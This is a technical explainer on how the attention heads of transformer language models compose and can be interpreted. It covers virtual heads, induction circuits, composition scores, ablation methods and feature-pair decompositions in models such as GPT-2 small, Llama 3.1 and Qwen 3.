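$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives the direct path, a term for each of the 24 heads acting alone, and a new term for each pair of a first-layer head and a second-layer head:

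$$(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big).$$

There are 144 such pairs, which makes 169 paths. It is quicker to count the choices at each layer. A path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip the layer, which gives 13 choices per layer and $13^2 = 169$ paths. The same rule gives $13^{12}$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, paths for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, leaving out the MLPs.

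Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derived the same structure a few months before Elhage and colleagues. They also count paths by length. A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths that go through exactly $l$ heads:

| Heads on the path | 2 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 144 |
| 2 | 144 | 9,504 |
| 3 or more | 0 | about 2.3 × 10¹³ |

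In a 12-layer model, three quarters of the paths go through 11 or 12 heads, but being numerous doesn't make long paths important. Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer attention networks on three toy tasks, then made predictions using randomly sampled paths, one path length at a time. Paths through a single head reached an accuracy above 0.8 at recalling memorised labels, 0.6 at sorting letters and 0.65 at finding the convex hull of a set of points. Long paths did little better than guessing.

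This may not mean that the layers work mostly on their own, because the expansion treats the attention patterns as fixed, while a later head's pattern depends on what earlier heads wrote. A path through one head in layer 6 can depend heavily on heads in layers 1 to 5 that are not on the path.

Elhage and colleagues warn that layer normalisation makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. MLPs are a bigger problem, because heads can also influence one another through them. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) examines a model trained to find routes through trees, whose MLPs made a weight-based analysis of the later layers intractable.

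### Composition through queries, keys and values

When a later head uses an earlier head's output, Elhage and colleagues call this composition. They distinguish three kinds, according to which of the later head's matrices reads the output:

| Kind | Where the later head reads the earlier output | What this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | in the query, at the destination | which sources the destination attends to |
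| K-composition | in the key, at the source | which destinations attend to that source |
| V-composition | in the value, at the source | what the later head passes on |

The 144 pair terms describe V-composition. By the mixed-product property,

$$(A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2})(A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}) = (A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}),$$

which has exactly the form of a single head. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Its pattern is $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, whose rows still sum to one, and its OV matrix is $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$, whose rank is still at most 64. (In papers that write vectors as rows, such as *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024), the two OV matrices appear in the opposite order.)

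If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already do this. A head that finds the subject of a clause could likewise combine with one that finds the previous clause. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 9,504 possible two-head virtual heads. Virtual heads might suit small tasks, such as carrying the tense of a text forward, that may not need a whole ordinary head with its own attention pattern and 64 dimensions.

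Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a product of this kind because they act inside the softmax. Take one first-layer head, and let $y_i$ be its output at position $i$, where the token vector is $e_i$. Leaving out the division by 8, a second-layer head's score is

$$(e_i + y_i)^T W_{QK}\,(e_j + y_j) = e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + y_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^T W_{QK}\, y_j + y_i^T W_{QK}\, y_j.$$

The first term involves no composition, the second is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the fourth uses both. With 12 heads in the first layer, each attention score in a second-layer head is the sum of 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms. These terms are separate from the 169 paths to the logits and don't add to any logit. The effect of a score also depends on the other scores in its row.

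Elhage and colleagues write each term as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$, where $A_q$ describes how information moved between positions before it reached the query, $A_k$ describes the same for the key, and $W$ describes how the two are compared. A pure K-composition term is $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_1} \otimes W$, with $W = W_E^T W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E$ when multiplied out to the vocabulary.

### How an induction head works

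The best-known use of K-composition is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan" here. Given "N" alone, it predicts common endings such as "athan" and "ancy". Given the whole prompt, it is much more confident of "athan". In the simplest version of the mechanism:

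1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from "athan" to the "N" before it, and adds a vector to the stream at "athan" that encodes "the previous token is N".
2. An induction head in a later layer computes a key at "athan". Its $W_K$ reads the added vector, so the key encodes "N".
3. At the final "N", the induction head's query encodes the current token, which is also "N". The query matches the key at "athan", and the head attends there.
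4. The OV matrix copies the token it finds, which raises the logit of "athan".

We can put numbers on this by building the two heads by hand. Shorten the prompt to a start marker, "N", "athan", "Mary" and "N". Let the first half of each stream vector hold the position's own token, and let the second half start out empty. The previous-token head copies the first half of one position's vector into the second half of the next position's. (The start marker can only attend to itself.) The induction head compares the destination's first half with the source's second half, and scores 4 for a match and 0 otherwise. Its OV matrix adds 5 to the logit of whichever token is in the source's first half. At the final "N", the induction head computes:

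| Source | Token held in second half | Score | Attention | Added to the source token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| N | start marker | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| athan | N | 4 | 0.93 | 4.66 |
| Mary | athan | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| N (the destination itself) | Mary | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Without the previous-token head, every score is 0 and every weight is 0.2. The induction head then adds 1 to the logit of "athan" and 2 to the logit of "N", which occurs twice. So the preference for "athan" depends entirely on the previous-token head, even though that head adds nothing directly to any logit if we assume that the unembedding reads only the first half. The induction head's values also read only the first half, so the two heads don't form a working virtual head, and the previous-token head affects the prediction only through the keys.

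In the notation for score terms, this mechanism is $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$, where $h_{-1}$ is the previous-token head. $\text{Id}$ means the query uses the destination's own token, and $A^{h_{-1}}$ means the key uses the token just before the source. $W$ has large entries where these two tokens match. With one layer, the key at "athan" could depend only on "athan" and its position, so it could not encode the "N". *KV Shifting Attention* cites a proof by Sanford and colleagues that one layer is not enough.

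Elhage and colleagues tested what these induction heads do by sampling tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeating the sequence three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with random text, but the heads still attended to the token that came after the previous copy of the current token. This is strong evidence about the heads' function, but any mechanism with the same function would produce the same result.

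Elhage and colleagues tested the mechanism by applying their eigenvalue score to two matrices for each head, the K-composition term $W$ and the token-level OV circuit. The mechanism requires $W$ to match tokens with themselves and the OV circuit to copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All of the induction heads had extremely positive scores on both. Elhage and colleagues raise the objection that this is circular, since they had picked these heads for their large K-composition, but they answer that a large matrix needn't have positive eigenvalues and that nothing in the selection favoured copying. That seems right, although positive eigenvalues in $W$ don't prove that this term outweighs the other 168 in the attention score. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) makes the same point after checking a hand-built induction pattern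 on repeated random vectors.

Elhage and colleagues found a more elaborate induction circuit in some two-layer models, where a first-layer head attends slightly further back than the previous token. They presume that this head allows a term $A^{h_{-1}} \otimes A^{h_{-2}} \otimes W$, which compares the token before the destination with the token two before the source. This would let a head match more than one token of context. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later used path patching to show that the minimal account leaves much of what induction heads do unexplained.

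*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a Q-composition version of the induction head alongside the usual one. A first-layer head attends from the current token to its earlier copy and brings back that copy's position vector. The second-layer head uses this position in its query and attends to the position one later. This only works if position vectors are in the residual stream, as they are in GPT-2 but not in Elhage and colleagues' models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* lists the two versions as K- and V-composition. This must be a mistake, because V-composition can't change where the later head attends.

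### Scoring composition from the weights

To find pairs of heads that might work together, Elhage and colleagues compare the earlier head's OV matrix with each of the matrices that could read its output. The composition score is

$$\frac{\lVert M\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}, \qquad M = \begin{cases} (W_{QK}^{h_2})^T & \text{for Q-composition} \\ W_{QK}^{h_2} & \text{for K-composition} \\ W_{OV}^{h_2} & \text{for V-composition,} \end{cases}$$

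where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Q-composition needs the transpose because the destination's vector goes on the left of $W_{QK}$.

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only if both matrices put all their strength into one shared direction. Two heads of GPT-2 small's size that use the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, score 1/8. Unrelated matrices score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, because random subspaces of a 768-dimensional space overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. For the hand-built pair, the K-composition score is 0.5 before any subtraction and the other two scores are exactly 0.

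In a two-layer model, their first diagram showed significant composition of one kind only: K-composition between the induction heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token. The diagram was wrong, because their software had used the factor-swapping shortcut for eigenvalues to compute the Frobenius norm. For K-composition the intended and the computed quantities were:

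| | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Intended | $\lVert (W_Q^{h_2})^T\, W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1}\, W_V^{h_1} \rVert_F$ |
| Computed, in one of two variants | $\lVert W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1}\, W_V^{h_1}\, (W_Q^{h_2})^T \rVert_F$ |

The second norm is large only if the later head's keys read what the earlier head writes and the earlier head reads the same directions as the later head's queries. An induction head and its previous-token head meet both conditions, since the previous-token head reads the token before the source, the induction head's queries read the current token, and the two must be comparable. Other kinds of composition mostly fail the second condition, so the bug happened to produce a measure that detected induction well but hid the rest.

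The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but it shows more composition overall than the original. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The article's main text still describes the original diagram, so its claim that only one first-layer head composes is outdated.

Even correct composition scores are noisy, partly because a few directions with large singular values can dominate them. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, computed the scores for another two-layer attention-only model. Of the two pairs joining its top two previous-token heads to its strongest induction head, only one had a high K-composition score, while many other pairs had fairly high ones. Preprocessing meant only to simplify the weights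 also changes the scores considerably.

Their alternative ignores the sizes of the weights and compares only the subspaces. It adds up $\cos^2\theta_k$ over the 64 principal angles between the subspace that one head writes to and the subspace that the other reads from. The sum ranges from 0 to 64, and random subspaces in GPT-2 small would give about 5.3. In the two-layer model it was large for both pairs and small for all others. In GPT-2 small the two measures rank head pairs similarly overall, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs this way causes some of that fall, since a pair can qualify by scoring high on only one measure. Because the alternative ignores size, it can also give a high score to two heads that share directions neither uses strongly.

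In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that in GPT-2 small, pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact did not reliably get a higher original score than random pairs. The score worked better when they split the earlier head's OV matrix into its singular components and scored each component separately. For a component $\sigma u v^T$, the score simplifies to $\lVert M u \rVert / \lVert M \rVert_F$, which measures how strongly the later head reads the direction $u$ that the component writes to.

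One component of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's components when paired with head 9.9, which copies names to the output. Deleting the top-scoring component from one of the four earlier heads studied usually reduced head 9.9's preference for attending to the right name by 7 to 14%. So splitting heads into components reveals real connections that the whole-matrix score misses. But this approach worked for the examples of Q- and V-composition and not for K-composition. That is odd, because K-composition between previous-token and induction heads made the score look useful in toy models.

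*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the K-composition scores of a two-layer model during training. The induction heads' scores with first-layer heads outside the induction circuit drop in the later stages.

### What a high score leaves out

The composition score depends only on the weights, so it doesn't reflect which activations occur in real text. Suppose an earlier head has two components. One writes to direction $u$ with strength 10 in response to some feature of the source, and the other writes to a perpendicular direction $w$ with strength 1 in response to a different feature. A later head that reads only $u$ gets a score of $10/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.995, and one that reads only $w$ gets 0.10. If the first feature never occurs in real text, the earlier head writes only to $w$, so the later head that scored 0.995 receives nothing from it and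 the one that scored 0.10 receives its entire output.

There is evidence for this concern. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* multiplies out a one-layer transformer into direct weights between its tokens, features and logits. The largest weight from the token "IN" to a next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight only makes predictions worse. Such weights can arise because many connections share the same narrow residual stream. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, and removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. The study concerns individual weights rather than pairs of heads, but composition scores depend on products of the same kind.

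A score also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a head that draws attention to a token from one that drives attention away. It leaves out anything that layers in between might add to the signal or cancel from it. Using it also assumes that the single head is the right unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks value and output matrices into smaller components with specialised roles, and finds these components spread over several heads. The paper calls this only suggestive evidence that heads share attention computations, but if they do, scoring one pair of heads at a time can miss a strong connection.

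One remedy is to start from activations. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) runs GPT-2 on the name task and breaks down the later heads' attention scores into contributions from earlier heads. Each edge in the resulting graph represents a direct causal effect on a score the model computed. The graph is based on the prompts used, so it may not hold for others.

### Measuring virtual heads by ablation

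In the uncorrected diagram V-composition looked negligible, so Elhage and colleagues had ignored virtual heads. They realised that 144 small terms might still matter together. One can't delete a virtual head from a running model, because its output never exists as a separate activation, and computing every path separately would be hopelessly slow in a deep model. They found a way to remove all paths above a given length at once:

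1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2 and saving the new ones. The logits now include the direct path and all single-head paths. Record the loss.
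4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run. Each repetition admits paths through one more head.

In step 2 every head reads a stream that holds only token vectors, so the saved outputs contain no composition through values. In step 3 the second-layer heads read the first layer's saved outputs, so what they save now includes the virtual heads, which reach the logits in step 4. The difference in loss between two consecutive runs is the marginal effect of paths of one length. A two-layer model takes four runs and a twelve-layer model takes fourteen. (With layer normalisation the split is approximate, because the normalising factor changes as outputs are added.)

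The virtual heads had a fairly small marginal effect in the two-layer model. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the second-layer heads' terms deserved the most attention among the single-head terms. They expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, but did not test this in that study.

This result concerns only V-composition. The forced patterns come from the complete model, so they already include the effects of Q- and K-composition at every step. In the hand-built example, step 3 of the method would attribute 4.66 on the logit of "athan" to the induction head and nothing to the previous-token head or the virtual head. Yet removing the previous-token head before step 1 would destroy the prediction. Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of the method could isolate Q- or K-composition.

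### Attention weights as explanations

Jain and Wallace disputed the common reading of an attention pattern as a measure of how much each token mattered to the prediction. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), they found that very different attention distributions could produce equivalent predictions, and argued that no single distribution could therefore be the explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. As *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out, the evidence came mostly from encoder models that classify whole texts, and it relied on testing how sensitive predictions were to changes in attention.

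Elhage and colleagues consider the attention pattern straightforward to interpret when a head acts alone in an attention-only model, because one can also calculate what each attended token adds to the logits. Patterns are harder to interpret when heads compose, for reasons that depend on the kind of composition. Under V-composition, the vector at a source position may contain information about other tokens, so a head can attend to "athan" without using "athan". Under Q- and K-composition, the pattern shows where a head attends but not which earlier heads caused it to attend there.

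For example, an induction head's attention pattern is informative because it points to the token that the model is about to repeat. The previous-token head's pattern is nearly useless by itself, since the head attends one token back on any text and the pattern doesn't indicate that the prediction depends on that head.

One response is to combine the patterns of several layers. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) describes attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention matrices after adding a term for the residual stream. With one head per layer and no rescaling, this gives

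$$(\text{Id} + A^{h_2})(\text{Id} + A^{h_1}) = \text{Id} + A^{h_1} + A^{h_2} + A^{h_2}A^{h_1}.$$

These are the position parts of the path expansion, including the virtual head's pattern, but without the OV matrices. A related method by Abnar and Zuidema treats attention as a flow through a network. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), this method agrees better with importance measures based on gradients and ablation than raw attention does.

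In the hand-built example, rollout picks the right token for the wrong reason. From the final "N", the product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ gives the first "N" a weight of 0.93, by way of "athan". The first "N" does matter, because without it no key would match. But its influence runs through the keys, and the virtual head moves no information because its OV matrix is zero. Rollout would give the same weight if the induction head found "athan" by some other means and the first "N" made no difference.

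Gradients aren't reliable here either, because the more strongly the induction head attends to "athan", the less a gradient-based method attributes to the key, and so to the "N" that made the key match. The rate at which an attention weight $A$ changes with its own score is $A(1 - A)$, which is 0.06 for the weight of 0.93 in the example. If a match scored 10 instead of 4, the rate would be about 0.0002. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues suggest induction heads as a test case for gradient-based methods. Replacing the first "N" with another letter avoids the problem, because the change is large enough to break the match.

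## Reading attention heads in current models

The algebra so far left out normalisation, mostly ignored position, and gave every head its own key and value matrices. Current models differ on all three counts, and some also normalise the queries and keys. One can still multiply out a head's weights, but the calculation may need a number measured while running the model, or may give a family of matrices instead of one.

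### Folding layer normalisation into the weights

In layer normalisation, subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying by the matrix $C = \text{Id} - \tfrac{1}{768}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and scaling by $\gamma$ amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix. One can merge both into the head's own weights, which leaves only the division by the standard deviation $\sigma$. For the query at position $i$ this gives

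$$W_Q\,\text{LN}(x_i) + b_Q = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\hat W_Q\, x_i + \hat b_Q, \qquad \hat W_Q = W_Q\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C, \qquad \hat b_Q = b_Q + W_Q\,\beta,$$

and keys and values work the same way. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 use the variant without mean subtraction, so $C$ and $\beta$ drop out and $\sigma$ becomes the root mean square of the entries.

This folding is exact. Leaving out terms that are the same for every source, the score before the division by 8 becomes

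$$\frac{x_i^T\, \hat W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{\hat b_Q^T\, \hat W_K\, x_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

The destination's $\sigma_i$ is the same along the whole row, so it scales the first term without changing how that term ranks the sources. The source's $\sigma_j$ can change the ranking. Suppose $x_i^T \hat W_{QK}\, x_j$ is 12 for one source and 10 for another, with $\sigma_j$ equal to 4 and 2 respectively and $\sigma_i$ equal to 1. The first terms are 3 and 5, so the source that looked weaker from the folded matrix gets the higher score.

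Recording $\sigma$ at every position of the prompt and dividing by it reproduces the model's scores. Without running the model, the folded matrix still gives the sign of each first term, because $\sigma$ is always positive. The message from a source likewise becomes $\hat W_{OV}\, x_j / \sigma_j$ plus a constant. The recorded values of $\sigma$ apply only to that run, because deleting a component from the residual stream changes them.

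### A different QK matrix for each distance

GPT-2 puts positions into the stream as vectors. Models with rotary position encoding instead turn each query and key through angles that depend on its position. A head of Llama 3.1-8B has 128 dimensions, which form 64 pairs, and the model treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $i$ it rotates pair $m$ by the angle $i\theta_m$. A dot product between two rotated vectors depends only on the difference between their angles, so the score depends on the distance $\Delta = i - j$:

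$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{128}}\; x_i^T\, W_{QK}^{(\Delta)}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK}^{(\Delta)} = W_Q^T\, R_\Delta\, W_K.$$

If a pair turns by one radian per token and its unrotated query and key are both (2, 0), it adds 4 to the dot product at distance 0, $4\cos 1 \approx 2.2$ at distance 1 and $4\cos 3 \approx -4.0$ at distance 3. The same two tokens therefore raise the score at one distance and lower it at another. In the original scheme, the fastest pair of a 128-dimensional head turns at this rate and completes a circle every 6.3 tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens.

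Nobody has to store thousands of matrices, because every one of them is a mixture of the same few. If $W_{Q,m}$ and $W_{K,m}$ are the two rows that belong to pair $m$, then

$$W_{QK}^{(\Delta)} = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \Big[\cos(\Delta\theta_m)\, W_{Q,m}^T W_{K,m} - \sin(\Delta\theta_m)\, W_{Q,m}^T J\, W_{K,m}\Big], \qquad J = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For two given vectors, this gives 128 numbers, which are enough to calculate the score exactly at any distance and plot it as a curve. Some programs pair neighbouring entries and others pair entries 64 apart, so it's worth checking which pairing a program uses. The OV matrix is unchanged because the model doesn't rotate values.

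Rotation also breaks two simplifications that hold for GPT-2. A key bias no longer cancels in the softmax, because the model rotates it along with the key, so it adds a different amount at each distance. The entries of the queries and keys also can't be mixed freely anymore, because most ways of mixing them would change some of the scores. Each pair of entries now has its own meaning, because it determines how a match depends on distance.

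### Heads that share keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but use the same keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, lists the dimensions of three such models:

| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Stream width | Head width |
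|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 26 | 8 | 4 | 2,304 | 256 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 8 | 4,096 | 128 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 36 | 32 | 8 | 2,560 | 128 |

With grouped-query attention, each query head still has its own QK and OV products. For query head $h$ in group $g$, these are $(W_Q^h)^T W_K^g$ and $W_O^h W_V^g$, with the rotation inserted where needed. Wessel notes that TransformerLens gives each query head its own copy of the shared matrices so that heads have the same numbering as in older models.

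The copies can mislead in two ways. The four heads of a group in Llama 3.1-8B read the source through the same 128 value directions, so high V-composition scores between all four and an earlier head are much weaker evidence than four independent findings. The copies also make it possible to change one head's keys without changing those of the others in its group. This is a legitimate experiment on the computation, but no edit to the original key matrix could reproduce it, because all four heads share that matrix.

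### When the model normalises queries and keys

Qwen 3 rescales each query and key to a fixed root mean square before rotating it, then multiplies the entries by learned weights. With these weights in diagonal matrices $D_q$ and $D_k$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\, W_Q^T\, D_q\, R_\Delta\, D_k\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{128}\;\,\text{rms}(W_Q x_i)\;\text{rms}(W_K x_j)}.$$

The numerator is still bilinear, but the whole score is not, because the denominator also depends on the vectors. If all the learned weights are 1, the score is $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$ times the cosine of the angle between the rotated query and key.

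Suppose a query points along (1, 0) and a key is (3, 0), with every other entry zero and no rotation. The cosine is 1 and the score is 11.3. Now suppose additional information in the source changes the key to (3, 4). The dot product with the query stays the same, but the key is longer, so the cosine falls to 0.6 and the score to 6.8. A property of the source that doesn't match anything in the query can therefore reduce attention to that source by lengthening the key.

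The query's root mean square scales every score in a row by the same factor, so it changes how sharply the head attends but not the order of the sources. The key's root mean square has to come from a run, or from the token vector when considering a specific token. The normalisation does remove an earlier difficulty. If the head has no query or key bias, doubling $x_j$ doubles both the key and its root mean square, so the stream's own $\sigma_j$ cancels out of the score, though it still affects the values.

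### Why token-level tables stop working

With these corrections, one can calculate the QK and OV matrices of any head in a current model. Multiplying them out to the vocabulary only partly describes a head in a later layer. The product $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$ covers the case where the head reads token embeddings, but a head in layer 20 reads the sum of an embedding and everything the earlier layers added. MLPs produced much of that sum, and what an MLP adds for a token depends on the context, so no fixed table can list it.

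Individual directions of the residual stream don't solve the problem, because a model can represent many more properties than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular (superposition). A head that reads the direction for one property then also picks up part of the others.

Researchers therefore replace the vocabulary with a learned dictionary of features. Most use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each stream vector from a few active features out of many thousands. This gives

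$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(x_i)$ is how strongly it is active, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Putting this into the bilinear form gives

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_b \;+\; \text{terms with } \varepsilon_i \text{ or } \varepsilon_j.$$

The coefficient $d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_b$ depends only on the weights and the dictionary, while the feature activations depend on the prompt. A dictionary of 20,000 features has 400 million feature pairs, but if 50 features are active at each position, only 2,500 pairs contribute to a given attention score.

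For example, let the stream have two dimensions and let $W_{QK}$ be the identity, so that the head simply compares directions. The feature "country" points along (1, 0) and the feature "language" along (0.6, 0.8). At the destination they are active at 3 and 1, and at the source at 1 and 2. The contributions are:

| | Source: country (1) | Source: language (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Destination: country (3) | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3.0 | 3 × 2 × 0.6 = 3.6 |
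| Destination: language (1) | 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.0 |

The entries sum to 9.2, which is also the dot product of the vectors (3.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6). The largest entry pairs "country" with "language", but it comes entirely from the overlap between the two features, since the head only compares directions. If the dictionary also missed a part (0.5, −0.5) of the source's vector, the true score would be 10.6, and the features would not explain 1.4 of it.

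The arithmetic is exact, but a different dictionary would split the same 10.6 differently. The error terms are also easy to forget, and Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derive this expansion without them in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same double sum with extra bias terms, and notes that it holds up to an approximation in the normalisation. Dividing by the values of $\sigma$ recorded on the prompt would make that approximation unnecessary.

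### From feature pairs to rules

Friedman and colleagues used the expansion to describe what the heads of GPT-2 small do on any text. They took an existing dictionary for the residual stream and trained a separate autoencoder on each head's output. For each output feature, they picked the 100 input features that promote it most through the value matrix, then the 100 query features that attend most strongly to each of those input features. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs of query and input features by the size of the weights or by gradients. Each top-ranked pair becomes a skip-gram rule. For example, the rule "If … then" accounts for most of what activates one feature in the first layer.

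To test the rules, they sampled 100 features per head and predicted whether each would be active on a given text. Around 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. The approximation was generally worse in higher layers and took more rules there. The test was fairly easy because it compared texts on which a feature was most active with texts on which it was inactive.

The rules also assume that the feature that draws attention to a source also determines what the head passes on. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this often need not be true. An induction head is a clear exception, because it finds the source using the token before the source, but copies the source token.

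Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic developed the same idea in 2025 and called it "QK attributions". As Friedman and colleagues describe it, this work extends attribution graphs, which trace how features give rise to one another on a single prompt. Earlier graphs took the attention pattern as given, so they didn't explain why a head attended where it did. The examples include induction, antonyms and checking whether an answer is correct. These explanations apply to particular prompts, whereas the rules are meant to hold across texts.

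### Separating a head's habits from its response to content

Much of an attention score may have little to do with the text. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) removes this part before looking for features. It splits every vector into the average at that position across a dataset and the remainder specific to the text, so each score has four terms:

| | Average key | Specific key |
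|---|---|---|
| **Average query** | the head's preference for certain positions | tokens that attract attention from any destination |
| **Specific query** | mostly cancels in the softmax | pairs of contents that match |

The specific-query, average-key term is usually about the same for every source, so it cancels. The specific-query, specific-key term is the one worth expanding into feature pairs.

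The study takes its features from a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several layers at once. The model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, writes simple children's stories. In an example for one head and two positions, one pair of features had a much larger coefficient than any other. If this were typical, a short list of pairs might approximate a whole attention layer, but one example can't show that it is typical. The study leaves layer normalisation and the OV side for future work.

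It also gives a reason to worry about the error term. When the researchers substituted the crosscoder's reconstructions in the MLPs, they preserved over 0.9 of the first layer's contribution to the loss but only 0.13 of the last layer's. These figures are for MLPs, not attention scores, but a list of feature pairs still describes the original model only as accurately as the dictionary reconstructs the model's vectors.

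### Finding a feature without a dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, work with the model's own queries and keys and train nothing. The researcher has to name a property in advance, such as the category of a word in a list. The method then has four steps:

1. Collect queries $q$ from many prompts. For each one, take a key $k^+$ from a source that matches the query in the chosen property and a key $k^-$ from one that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
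2. Average the products $q\,(k^+)^T$ and $q\,(k^-)^T$ over the prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. Call the result $\Delta C$.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$. The strongest left and right singular vectors give the directions that carry the property in the queries and in the keys. Their number is the property's estimated rank.
4. Swap the parts of two sources' keys that lie in those directions, and measure how much attention moves from one source to the other.

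The sum of the diagonal of $\Delta C$ is the average of $q \cdot k^+ - q \cdot k^-$, which is how much the property raises the score on average. Each singular component $\sigma u v^T$ contributes $\sigma\,(u \cdot v)$ to this average. Even a component with a large singular value contributes nothing if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, which is why the swap in the last step matters.

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a single attention head trained to find one of 16 vectors by two hidden properties. When the head had enough dimensions for both, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each, and swapping both parts of the keys moved all the attention to the new target. With too few dimensions, the head put the two properties in superposition, and the method recovered the wrong number of dimensions. Even with more than enough dimensions, the head divided each property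 into smaller independent parts, so a property that a researcher names may not be the unit the model uses.

They then turned to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. For Llama, they built 2,000 prompts that list items from several categories and then ask for one category, and studied three heads that attend to the right items. $\Delta C$ had rank 1 for each of five categories. This may be weak evidence about the model, because if every prompt in the fruit set asks for fruit, the query hardly varies, and $\Delta C$ is then close to an average query times the difference between two average keys, which has rank 1 whatever the keys contain. Swapping the keys' components in the five directions gave better evidence, since it moved much more attention than a random five-dimensional swap, though it did not move all of the attention.

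Another set of prompts listed nine objects in boxes and asked which box held one of them. A model can answer using the order of the object-box pairs or the identity of the object. The directions for order usually had rank 2 or 3, and those for identity had rank 9 or 10. Swapping either set of directions moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

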